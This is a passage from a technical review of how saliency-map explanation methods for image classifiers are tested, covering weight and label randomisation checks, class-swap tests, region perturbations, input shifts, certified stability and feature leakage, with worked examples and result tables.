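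Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They measured similarity in four ways:

- rank correlation between the pixel scores, with their signs
- rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores
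- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions

To calibrate the measures, they compared the maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a score near zero means that two maps are no more alike than a map and noise.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed with the weights, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, did not. For example, in an Inception v4 network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided maps for the trained and fully random networks were almost indistinguishable.

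Randomising layers independently gave similar results, and guided maps barely changed whichever layer was randomised. Nie and colleagues found a larger change in VGG-16, where randomising the first layer blurred the whole map.

Sixt and colleagues later repeated the cascading test with more methods. DeepLIFT passed, but guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad and several versions of LRP failed. In VGG-16, guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when only the last layer was random. Randomising the last layer is the most important step for testing class evidence, because that layer turns shared features into separate class scores. When it alone is random, the map is effectively explaining the score for a class that the network never learned.

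### Training on random labels

Because a network with random weights is an unusual thing to explain, Adebayo and colleagues also compared two trained networks, one using the true labels and one using shuffled labels. They trained the second until it had memorised more than 95% of its training labels. It does no better than guessing on new images, because it has learned no real relationship between images and labels.

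| Method | Random weights, from the top down | Random training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | signs change, outlines remain | signs change, outlines remain |

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depends on the similarity measure. In Inception v3, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the explanation maps.

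Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the image, whose structure dominates the product. A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. In an image roughly like a digit on a black background, 80% of the pixels might be zero and the rest equally bright. If this image is multiplied separately by two unrelated maps of random numbers, the absolute values of the two products have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both are zero on the same 80% of the pixels. If the signs are kept, the correlation is 0.

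According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly objected that integrated gradients pass the test if the attributions keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues had reported results both with and without signs, so the dispute is about which result should count. A test of the method should keep the signs because they distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, but a user who looks only at brightness sees the unsigned version, which fails.

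### Edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some maps for Inception v3, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Such a picture can seem to explain a classification simply because the object's edges are where a viewer expects the evidence to be.

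The randomisation results are stronger evidence against a map than its resemblance to an edge detector's output, because they show that outlines appear in the map even when the network has learned nothing. The resemblance alone does not discredit a map, since a classifier may well rely on outlines.

Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network small enough to show where the outlines come from. It applies one 3 by 3 kernel to a grey image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them all up. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

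Σ a(k, l) · w(k, l),

where the sum runs over the nine units whose patches contain the pixel, w is the kernel weight that connects each unit to the pixel, and a is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The gradient thus depends only on which of the nine units are active. In a flat area the pattern of activity is the same everywhere, so the pixels all get the same score. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score.

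The same thing happens in one dimension, with no class involved and a kernel that could be random. For the row (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5) and the kernel (2, −1), only the unit that straddles the step is inactive, because 2 × 1 − 5 = −3. The gradient is (2, 1, 1, −1, 2, 1, 1, −1). Away from the ends of the row, every flat pixel has a gradient of 1, and the two pixels at the step have gradients of −1 and 2.

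The example also shows how such a network differs from an ordinary edge detector. Raising the right half from 5 to 50 does not change the map, even though this makes the edge much stronger. A step down from 5 to 1 does not appear in the map, because every unit stays active. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle holds for deeper networks.

### Does the task decide the result?

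Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail these tests because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network marks the digit, but a random network that responds to any bright stroke may give the same map. In that case, the similarity can't be used to judge the explanation method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

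They therefore designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should respond to different things:

- In one task, half of the digits lack their lower part, and the network has to tell complete digits from incomplete ones.
- In another, a digit may appear together with a rectangle or a circle. One network learns to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
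- In a third, each image joins two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the espresso's group of five classes determines the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy.

In the examples shown, guided backpropagation and the gradient map both passed all three tests. On the paired photographs, maps for a random network marked both halves, while those for the trained network marked only the espresso.

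These results refute the general claim by Adebayo and colleagues that methods such as guided backpropagation are "independent" of the model. However, they do not show that guided maps are reliable for ordinary classifiers, where the failures occurred. The results also fit the theory that a guided map shows what passes through the network's filters. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn filters that barely respond to them, and the baboon then fades from the map for every class.

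The experiments compare different networks, not different classes within one network. Each paired image contains only one object from the group that determines the label, so it contains no evidence for a second class. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method should depend on the model it explains, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise, layer order and rankings

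Another objection, from Binder and colleagues, is that a noisy map looks sensitive even if its content has not changed. They prove that, among maps whose patches are not negatively correlated, SSIM is lowest when the correlation is zero, as it is for independent noise. Rank correlation and squared distance have the same weakness.

Suppose a map consists of a fixed signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 4, and new weights redraw only the noise. If the average brightness stays the same, the SSIM between the old and new maps is about 2 × 1/(5 + 5) = 0.2. The map seems to have changed a great deal, although its signal is the same. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the weight randomisation test favours them.

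They also argue that when layers are randomised from the top down, a faithful map should stay blank, before and after randomisation, wherever the intact lower layers don't respond to the input. In ResNets, the shortcut connections also bypass the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the old and new logits remained clearly correlated.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a bound for a single neuron that receives a group of strong inputs and a group of weak ones. Let every strong input be at least K times as large as every weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

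1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π,

where γ is the square root of the number of weak inputs divided by the number of strong ones. For groups of equal size and K = 5, this is about 6%. With four times as many weak inputs, it is 12%. Regions that strongly excite the lower layers will therefore usually stay prominent in a faithful map.

This is a good reason to expect some similarity, but it does not justify a map that hardly changes, because randomising the upper layers still alters which strong features count for a class and which count against it. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, and advise against using it to rank methods that pass. Guided backpropagation's good results in their blurring tests are compatible with its poor results under randomisation, since blurring the object can lower the class score even if the map would have marked that object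 for any class.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed changes to the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). To reduce noise, they averaged the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them. Gradient-based methods then looked less sensitive, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. The noise objection is therefore correct, but the noise that averaging removed accounted for only about a tenth of the gap.

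Layer order made more difference, as Hedström and colleagues found when they randomised the same networks from the bottom up. Accuracy dropped to chance after one layer was randomised in either order, but every method's maps changed more when the lower layers were randomised first. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, now changed clearly.

Bottom-up randomisation addresses the objection that intact lower layers preserve the image's features. But it also makes the test easier for guided backpropagation to pass, because it immediately changes the ReLU masks that guided maps depend on. A map could pass because it reflects these masks, even if it does not depend on the layers that separate the classes. Randomising the top layers is still the better check for class evidence, as long as passing does not require a completely different map.

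Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version that compares the entropy of maps instead of their individual pixels. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy of this histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. It then measures the relative increase in entropy after all weights are randomised. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad on this measure.

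That ranking is hard to interpret because a histogram ignores where the scores are. In the four-pixel example, changing the class can move the guided map's marks to the opposite end of the row while the entropy stays the same. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also ranked below randomly generated maps in some settings.

Hedström and colleagues compared the tests themselves by scoring each from 0 to 1 on how stable it was under small disturbances and how strongly it reacted to large ones. One of the new versions scored best in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and explanation methods, though the margins were often small and the best score was 0.74. A test can score well on this scale and still measure the wrong property.

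All the methods they tried changed to some extent under randomisation, so they consider all of them to pass a simple yes-or-no test. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses guided backpropagation as the example of a sanity-check failure and attributes the failure to its modified backward rule.

### Swapping the class in one network

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, keep the image and the network fixed and generate maps for the two most likely classes. They take the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map and calculate the share that appears in both. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median share is below 50%.

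They applied this only to class activation maps and related methods, such as Grad-CAM, which do not propagate a signal back to the pixels. The results are therefore not evidence about gradient maps, DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. The table covers ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
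| Ablation-CAM | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Grad-CAM++ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| LayerCAM | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Score-CAM | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| CASE | passes | passes | passes | passes |

CASE, the paper's own method, takes the class's gradient at a late layer and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with that class. This removes what similar classes share, so it is unsurprising that CASE's maps overlap less.

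Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so its failures here show that a map can depend on the weights and still not separate the two leading classes. The results also depend on the choice of layer, since only CASE and Score-CAM passed when Williamson and colleagues used DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolution.

The 50% threshold is lenient. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of their top pixels, so a method can pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance. But the two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of cat, so a failure does not always mean that the map is wrong.

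A pass can also be misleading. Score-CAM passed overall on ResNet, but in the paper's own ResNet examples it often gave identical or blank maps for the two classes. Noise would be a further problem if the same test were applied to pixel gradients, because their strongest pixels are so unstable that two maps could share few of them whatever the classes have in common.

Williamson and colleagues also masked the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. In VGG-19, it fell by 0.132 for CASE and by 0.154 for LayerCAM, which had failed the class test. They suggest that the features that best separate two classes are not always those that most affect the network's confidence. For example, if the cat and dog scores both depend on fur, masking the fur may lower confidence more than masking the whiskers.

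### Why a misleading map can pass

A reliable explanation must change when the class being explained is swapped for another, if the network uses different evidence for the two classes, as with a cat and a dog at opposite ends of a photograph. It must also change when the weights are randomised, if the new weights change what the output depends on.

Passing these tests is not enough to show that an explanation is reliable, because part of a map can change while a filter-level pattern stays the same. The paired scores in the gradient maps of the four-pixel example are one such pattern.

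These experiments compare maps only with other maps, so a map can pass even if all its marks are in the wrong place. If every map from a successful method is flipped from left to right, a mark that belonged on a cat may now lie on a sofa. Yet the flipped maps change exactly as much as the originals did when the class, weights or labels change, and the rank correlations between them are identical. Detecting the error requires changing the marked pixels and measuring the effect on the output.

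## Experiments that perturb the object, the background or a small patch

Researchers can alter part of a photograph and measure how the network's output and the explanation map change. The change in output shows whether the network depends on the altered pixels. The change in the map is harder to interpret because the filters spread the effect of a local alteration to unaltered pixels. For example, altering only the background may also change the map on the object beside it.

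### How far a local change can spread

Suppose a network has one convolutional layer with kernel width k and stride 1, a ReLU and a linear readout, and we alter m adjacent pixels in one row of its input.

1. In the forward pass, the alteration reaches every unit whose kernel overlaps at least one altered pixel. There are m + k − 1 such units, and any of them may switch between active and inactive.
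2. In the backward pass, each active unit adds a kernel copy k pixels wide to the gradient map. If a unit switches, its copy appears or disappears. The copies of m + k − 1 adjacent units cover (m + k − 1) + (k − 1) pixels.

The map can therefore change over m + 2(k − 1) pixels, which is k − 1 more on each side than the alteration itself. In an image, the same count applies to height and width. For an altered patch of 8 by 8 pixels:

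| Kernel | Units reached | Part of the map that can change | Untouched pixels in that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 10 × 10 | 12 × 12 | 80 |
| 7 × 7 | 14 × 14 | 20 × 20 | 336 |
| 11 × 11 | 18 × 18 | 28 × 28 | 720 |

With the same patch, an 11 by 11 kernel can change the scores of nine times as many untouched pixels as a 3 by 3 kernel. A wide change in the map therefore does not by itself show that the network now relies on different parts of the image.

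These are upper limits. Gradient and guided maps change only if a unit switches on or off, because the kernels and readout weights stay the same. The four-pixel network introduced at the start, with kernel (1, −1) and readout weights (1, 1, −1), illustrates several cases.

| Image | Logit | Gradient map | Guided map | DeconvNet map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 0), the original | 0 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
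| (3, 1, 2, 0.1) | 0.1 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| (3, 1, 2, 3) | 2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| (3, 4, 2, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, −2, 1) | (0, 1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |

Raising the last pixel to 0.1 changes the logit but none of the maps. Raising it to 3 switches off the third unit. The gradient map loses that unit's kernel copy, while the guided map stays the same because it already excluded the unit's negative signal. Raising the second pixel to 4 leaves the logit at 0 but changes the gradient at the first three pixels, the maximum width given by the formula for m = 1 and k = 2.

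In a deeper network, the area of the map that a patch can affect depends on the receptive field instead of the kernel. If r is the width of the receptive field in the last layer with a ReLU or max-pooling, altering a patch m pixels wide can change the map over a width of at most m + 2(r − 1) pixels. Ten layers of 3 by 3 kernels at stride 1 have r = 21, so an 8 by 8 patch can affect an area of 48 by 48 pixels. ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field of 427 pixels is wider than its standard input image, so altering one pixel could in principle change the whole map. One pixel could also do this in any network with a ReLU in its fully connected layers. The largest changes are probably near the patch, because the effective receptive field is much narrower than the theoretical one.

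*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) traces how changing a single pixel alters the activations in each successive layer until the network picks a different class. Changing a neighbouring pixel instead often changed the class too. The paper concludes that the vulnerable parts are receptive fields rather than individual pixels.

### Why DeconvNet without pooling ignores the image

The DeconvNet map is the same in every row of the table. This holds for any network without max-pooling if the backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at a fixed logit.

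In such a network, DeconvNet's backward pass only applies fixed kernels and sets negative signals to zero, regardless of the forward pass, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes. The signal at the top is the same for every image, so the signal leaving each layer is too, down to the pixels. Altering the object or background, or swapping in another photograph, therefore does not change the map.

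Nie and colleagues proved that DeconvNet gives noise in a random network without pooling. By the argument above, it gives the same noise for every photograph. Training changes the map but does not make it depend on the image, so a trained network without max-pooling has one fixed DeconvNet map per class.

Two common practices can hide this. If the backward pass starts from the logit's positive value instead of 1, the map's brightness changes with the logit. If the software always explains the top-ranked class, the map changes whenever the decision does, but only from one fixed map to another.

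Max-pooling brings information about the image into the DeconvNet map through the switches. A pooling window of width q after a convolution with kernel width k increases the receptive field to k + q − 1. With a 3 by 3 kernel and 2 by 2 pooling, altering an 8 by 8 patch can then change the map over at most 14 by 14 pixels.

### Altering only the object or only the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested what classifiers depend on by adding random noise to one region at a time. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with outlines of the objects. On some 5,000 test photographs, they added noise at seven strengths, ten times each, to either the object or the background. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

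RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. A network with accuracies of 80% and 60% has an RFS of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

On average, the networks depended more on the object than on the background. ResNets trained to resist adversarial images had the lowest RFS, well below ordinary ResNets. The balance also varied by class, and noise in the background often hurt the recognition of ships more than noise on the ship did. Equal noise per pixel puts more total noise into a larger region, but the results were similar when Moayeri and colleagues equalised the total.

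They then found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, despite the large differences in RFS. A map that highlights the object therefore does not show that the network depends mainly on the object. The maps were still useful for finding individual cases. The photographs with the least saliency on the object relative to the background suggested that water was a cue for ships and twigs were a cue for birds.

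Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Top-GAP*, used a targeted change instead of random noise. Top-GAP builds and trains a classifier so that only the highest-scoring positions in its final maps count towards a class. To test whether this reduces dependence on the background, they attacked the bird and the background separately in photographs from the CUB dataset. Each attack changed every pixel value in that region by 1 on a scale of 255, up or down, in the direction that should worsen the classification according to the gradient. The attack distance is the error rate after attacking the bird minus the error rate after attacking the background.

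The table also gives the overlap between each network's map and the bird (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together). The maps come from Grad-CAM for the standard networks and from Top-GAP's own output for the modified ones.

| Network | Attack distance, standard | Attack distance, Top-GAP | Overlap, standard | Overlap, Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.323 | 0.414 |
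| ResNet-18 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.268 | 0.435 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.078 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.389 |

Top-GAP networks were more vulnerable on the bird relative to the background, as intended. Selection may explain part of the improvement, because the paper reports the best result among several settings for the number of positions.

The small distances in the first column don't establish that standard networks concentrate on all pixels equally, which is what Nieradzik and colleagues infer from them. The distances would also be small if both attacks almost always failed or almost always succeeded. The two regions also differ in size. If the background covers three times as many pixels as the bird and both attacks do equal damage, each bird pixel matters more on average than each background pixel.

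The two measures rank the three standard networks in opposite orders. ConvNeXt has the largest attack distance, so by that measure it depends most on the bird, yet its Grad-CAM map overlaps least with the bird. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with that of Moayeri and colleagues.

The attack is closely related to the gradient map because a very small change raises the loss (the training error) by the step size times the sum of the absolute gradients in the region. The attack therefore tests whether this sum predicts the damage from a tiny, coordinated change. Random noise does not test this, because its positive and negative effects partly cancel.

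A gradient-based map can also put most of its weight outside the object. *ConwayNet* (2026) reports that a plain convolutional network trained on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, had higher saliency off the character than on it in 94% of images. These maps could be accurate, because a new stroke in an empty area can turn one letter into another. The paper also includes a check that doesn't use gradients. It replaces the same number of pixels with noise in each condition, so the regions' different sizes don't skew the comparison.

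### A changed decision and a changed explanation

Suppose a small change to an image makes a network label a dog as a cat. Comparing the "dog" maps from before and after the change shows how the explanation for that class changed. Differences between the old "dog" map and the new "cat" map also reflect the switch in the class being explained.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, tested guided backpropagation on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using one attack that changed a few pixels strongly and another that changed all pixels slightly. After the few-pixel attack, the map for the correct class stayed almost the same, while the map for the wrong class concentrated around the altered pixels. After the attack on all pixels, both maps became more diffuse. They judged the maps by eye, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

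Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, found the opposite problem in a VGG-16. Adversarial attacks changed the network's decision, but for every existing method they tried, the map for the new class looked the same as the map for the old one. Gu and Tresp argue that a map should reflect the decision, so it should have changed even though the object was still in the picture.

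They traced part of the problem to how people display guided maps. In photographs with several labelled objects, they compared the guided maps for two of the classes. The maps had zeros at almost the same pixels, but their average scores differed by up to 80%. Standard software rescales each map to the full colour range, which hides these differences.

However, different averages are weak evidence of class sensitivity. According to Nie and colleagues, the maps for all classes are nearly multiples of one map, and multiples have the same zeros but different averages. A better test is to divide each of two maps by its total and subtract one from the other, which would leave nothing if they were exact multiples. Gu and Tresp did this, then altered the pixels that the result marked as supporting the wrong class. This restored more of the network's accuracy on attacked images than altering pixels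 chosen with other maps. The small differences between guided maps therefore seem to contain some class information, although the ordinary display does not show it.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the Model*, showed that the on/off pattern of a network's units contains much of the information behind the decision. They recorded the ReLU masks and pooling switches for a photograph, then imposed them while running the network on an empty image. VGG-16 still classified 57.5% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.8% normally, and ResNet50 classified 56.9% correctly, compared with 74.4%. Gradient maps of a fixed logit change only when this pattern changes, so a change in the map may well concern the decision, although the last row of the four-pixel table shows that it need not.

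A test can also alter an image so that the map should change in a known direction. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes into a photograph an object that the network has learned to ignore. The input dependence rate is the share of correctly classified photographs in which the region the object covers gets a lower score with the object than without it. This test is hard for methods that trace edges, because the pasted object adds new edges.

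### Constant shifts of the input

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) shifted the pixel values of every image without changing the network's output. Their first network took images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and their second had the same weights but took the same images with values from −1 to 0. To compensate for the shift s, they changed each first-layer bias b (the constant added to a unit's weighted sum) to b − w·s in the second network, where w is the unit's weights. The first-layer activations, logits and gradients are then identical in both networks, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that the saliency maps should be too.

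They also tried a shift that added a picture of checkered boxes to every image instead of a constant.

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, guided backpropagation | same | same, by the algebra |
| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero image | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients from the darkest image | same | changes |
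| Deep Taylor decomposition from zero | changes | changes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition from a reference fitted to the data | same | same |

SmoothGrad behaved like the method it averaged. Kindermans and colleagues group DeconvNet with guided backpropagation but show no DeconvNet map. That map would also stay the same, because the weights and any pooling switches are identical.

The four-pixel network shows why gradient times input fails. Subtracting 1 from every pixel gives (2, 0, 1, −1) and leaves all pre-activations unchanged, since the kernel's weights sum to zero. The gradient stays at (1, −1, −1, 1), but gradient times input changes from (3, −1, −2, 0) to (2, 0, −1, −1). The second pixel's score goes from −1 to 0, and the last pixel's goes from 0 to −1.

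Whether this is an error depends on the question. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the method compares the image with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. The results can reasonably differ, but users need to know which comparison they are looking at. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is reliable. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps pass because they depend only on the weights and on which units are active, and guided backpropagation passes even where its maps barely differ between classes.

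The network in this experiment was fully connected. In a convolutional layer, a uniform shift changes every pre-activation of a filter by the same amount, except at borders padded with zeros, so the filter's single bias can cancel it elsewhere. A checkered shift changes the pre-activations by different amounts at different positions, which a single bias generally can't cancel. The results in the second column therefore don't apply directly to convolutional classifiers.

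### Stability under small changes

Han and colleagues measured how much a map changes when slight random noise is added to the image. For 752 ImageNet photographs, they divided each map by its largest score and recorded the greatest distance between the original image's map and those of its noisy versions, so lower values mean more stable maps.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.181 | 0.172 |
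| Guided backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.190 | 0.166 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.583 | 0.757 |

Guided backpropagation looks the most stable and Grad-CAM the least, but the measure gives better scores to maps with few bright pixels. Moving a map's only bright pixel to the wrong place produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.4 from the original map. Lowering every score in a 224 by 224 map by 0.1 hardly affects its meaning but produces a distance of 22.4. Guided backpropagation maps were among the sparsest in the study, while Grad-CAM maps are broad and smooth.

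Tests with random noise also underestimate how much a deliberate alteration can change a map. Han and colleagues tested alterations that were invisible and barely changed the logits, but made the map more like that of another photograph. In one example, a goldfish disappeared from the maps of every method except their own.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide a guarantee that covers every small alteration, including deliberate ones. They mark each pixel as important if its score is in the map's top K% and unimportant otherwise, and repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the photograph. They certify a pixel if they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that it would get the same mark in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and abstain otherwise.

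The certified mark cannot change under any alteration shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10,

where σ is the noise level, τ is the 75% threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An alteration's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all three colour values by 1/255 stays within this limit only for patches of up to 14 by 14 pixels. Doing so across a whole 224 by 224 photograph gives a length of 1.52, about 15 times the limit. The guarantee is therefore too narrow to cover the attacks in the Top-GAP study on any but very small regions.

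Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs. At the pixel level, they could certify almost no pixels for gradient maps and guided backpropagation. RISE and LRP did best. The near-zero rates show that noise easily reshuffles the ranking of pixels, although an uncertified pixel is not necessarily unstable. A pixel with the same mark in 80 of the 100 noisy copies is still too uncertain to certify.

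The result reversed for maps computed at ResNet-18's last spatial layer and then enlarged. Gradient and guided maps then had some of the highest certification rates, because they consisted of an almost constant grid. In a test with four photographs side by side, these grids were no better than chance at marking the right one. The grid is a filter-level pattern that is stable because it hardly depends on the image. DeconvNet without max-pooling would have an even higher certification rate, because with a fixed logit its map is the same for every noisy copy, so every pixel would be certified.

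The guarantee also applies only to the marks after averaging over noisy copies, so the original gradient map could still change under an alteration that the certificate covers.

### Varying the kernel and the region together

There is little direct evidence on how kernel size and perturbation region jointly affect gradient or DeconvNet maps. The closest studies either vary only the region or measure something other than these maps.

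Selvaraju and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the mask size from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels. They made occlusion maps by sliding each mask over a photograph and recording the change in the class score. They preferred 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that size matters because a very large mask no longer tests a local feature, and a very small one can't cover a whole pattern.

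Moayeri and colleagues came closest to varying both. Besides convolutional networks, they tested vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and apply the same filters to each. Increasing the patch size from 16 by 16 to 32 by 32 pixels lowered the relative foreground sensitivity, possibly because larger patches more often contain both object and background, so noise in the background also disturbs information about the object. However, the experiment measured accuracy, not explanation maps, and vision transformers do not slide overlapping kernels over the image.

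| Study | Filter size | Altered region | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | fixed | masks of six sizes | occlusion maps |
| Moayeri and colleagues | patches of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 | object or background | accuracy |
| Nieradzik and colleagues | not isolated | object or background | error rate |
| Kotyan and Vargas | fixed | a few pixels or all | guided maps, by eye |

For an 8 by 8 patch, the formula m + 2(k − 1) gives the part of the map that can change a width of 12 pixels with a 3 by 3 kernel and 28 pixels with an 11 by 11 kernel. For a region of 100 by 100 pixels, the width increases only from 104 to 120. Kernel size should therefore matter most in experiments with small patches, but none of these studies tests this.

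## Tests where the location of the evidence is known

The "pointing game", a common test, scores a map by how well it matches the region a person expects to matter. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) criticises this test because the network may rely on a different region. For example, a classifier may label a photograph "baseball bat" because it has learned to recognise the hitter and the glove instead of the bat. A map that marks the glove is then correct, but a comparison with a hand-drawn outline of the bat would rank it below a map that wrongly marks the bat.

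Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance where the evidence is. Some design images in which only one region is related to the label, but they then have to check what the network learned, because it may still respond to other regions. Others build a network in which some pixels have no path to the output. Those pixels certainly cannot be evidence, but this design doesn't establish which of the remaining pixels are.

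### A digit and a decoy

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image is a stack of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

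A ResNet18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the line pattern, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image, so a map of the evidence should mark only the digit. But the gradient maps of both networks marked the line pattern as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient marks every place where a digit could have been, and called this "feature leakage". To test this, they made a second dataset with the digit always on top. Networks trained on it gave gradient maps that marked only the digit. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

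This comparison also helps to separate leakage from filter-level patterns. Both datasets contain the same line pattern, and the ResNet18 has the same kernel sizes, strides and pooling for both. The explanations highlight the decoy in only one dataset, so the cause must be what the network learned about where digits appear. The marks are not remnants of the random starting weights either, since gradients before and after training were uncorrelated on four ordinary image datasets.

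A convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere, but it can still learn where the blocks are because the blocks lie close to the image border. Networks trained with the digit on top classified only about 55% of images correctly when the digit was at the bottom.

A leaking gradient map may be an accurate record of sensitivity, because drawing part of a digit over the line pattern could well change the logit. Shah and colleagues accept that the leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user would take the marks to mean that the line pattern itself mattered. The pattern may have mattered slightly, because occlusion maps, which measure actual changes in the output, leaked too. Blanking out the pattern did not change the predicted class, but it could have changed the logit.

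Guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LRP also leaked on BlockMNIST, meaning that they marked the block without the digit as well as the digit. When the digit was always on top, they marked only the digit, except for LRP in the ResNet18. Shah and colleagues did not test DeconvNet.

### A proof of feature leakage

The proof uses a simpler dataset. Each image consists of d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The second half never contains the pattern, and every block contains a little noise. The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many ReLU units.

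Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it leads to a maximum-margin classifier. For weights of a given total size, this classifier makes the lowest score for a correct class as high as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second half, whichever block contains the pattern.

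The proof gives a candidate classifier and shows that no other has a larger margin. The candidate weights every block in the first half equally because the pattern is equally likely to appear in each. Unequal weights would use more of the fixed total without raising the margin.

With one pixel per block and no noise, the classifier is, apart from its scale,

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s),

where s is the sum of the pixels in the first half. Take an image of four pixels, of which only the first two can contain the signal. For the image (1, 0, 0, 0), s is 1 and the output is 2 − 0 = 2. Only the first ReLU is active, so the gradient map is (1, 1, 0, 0). The image (0, −1, 0, 0) belongs to the other class and has the signal in a different place, but its gradient map is also (1, 1, 0, 0). The map correctly leaves out the last two pixels but cannot show which of the first two contains the signal.

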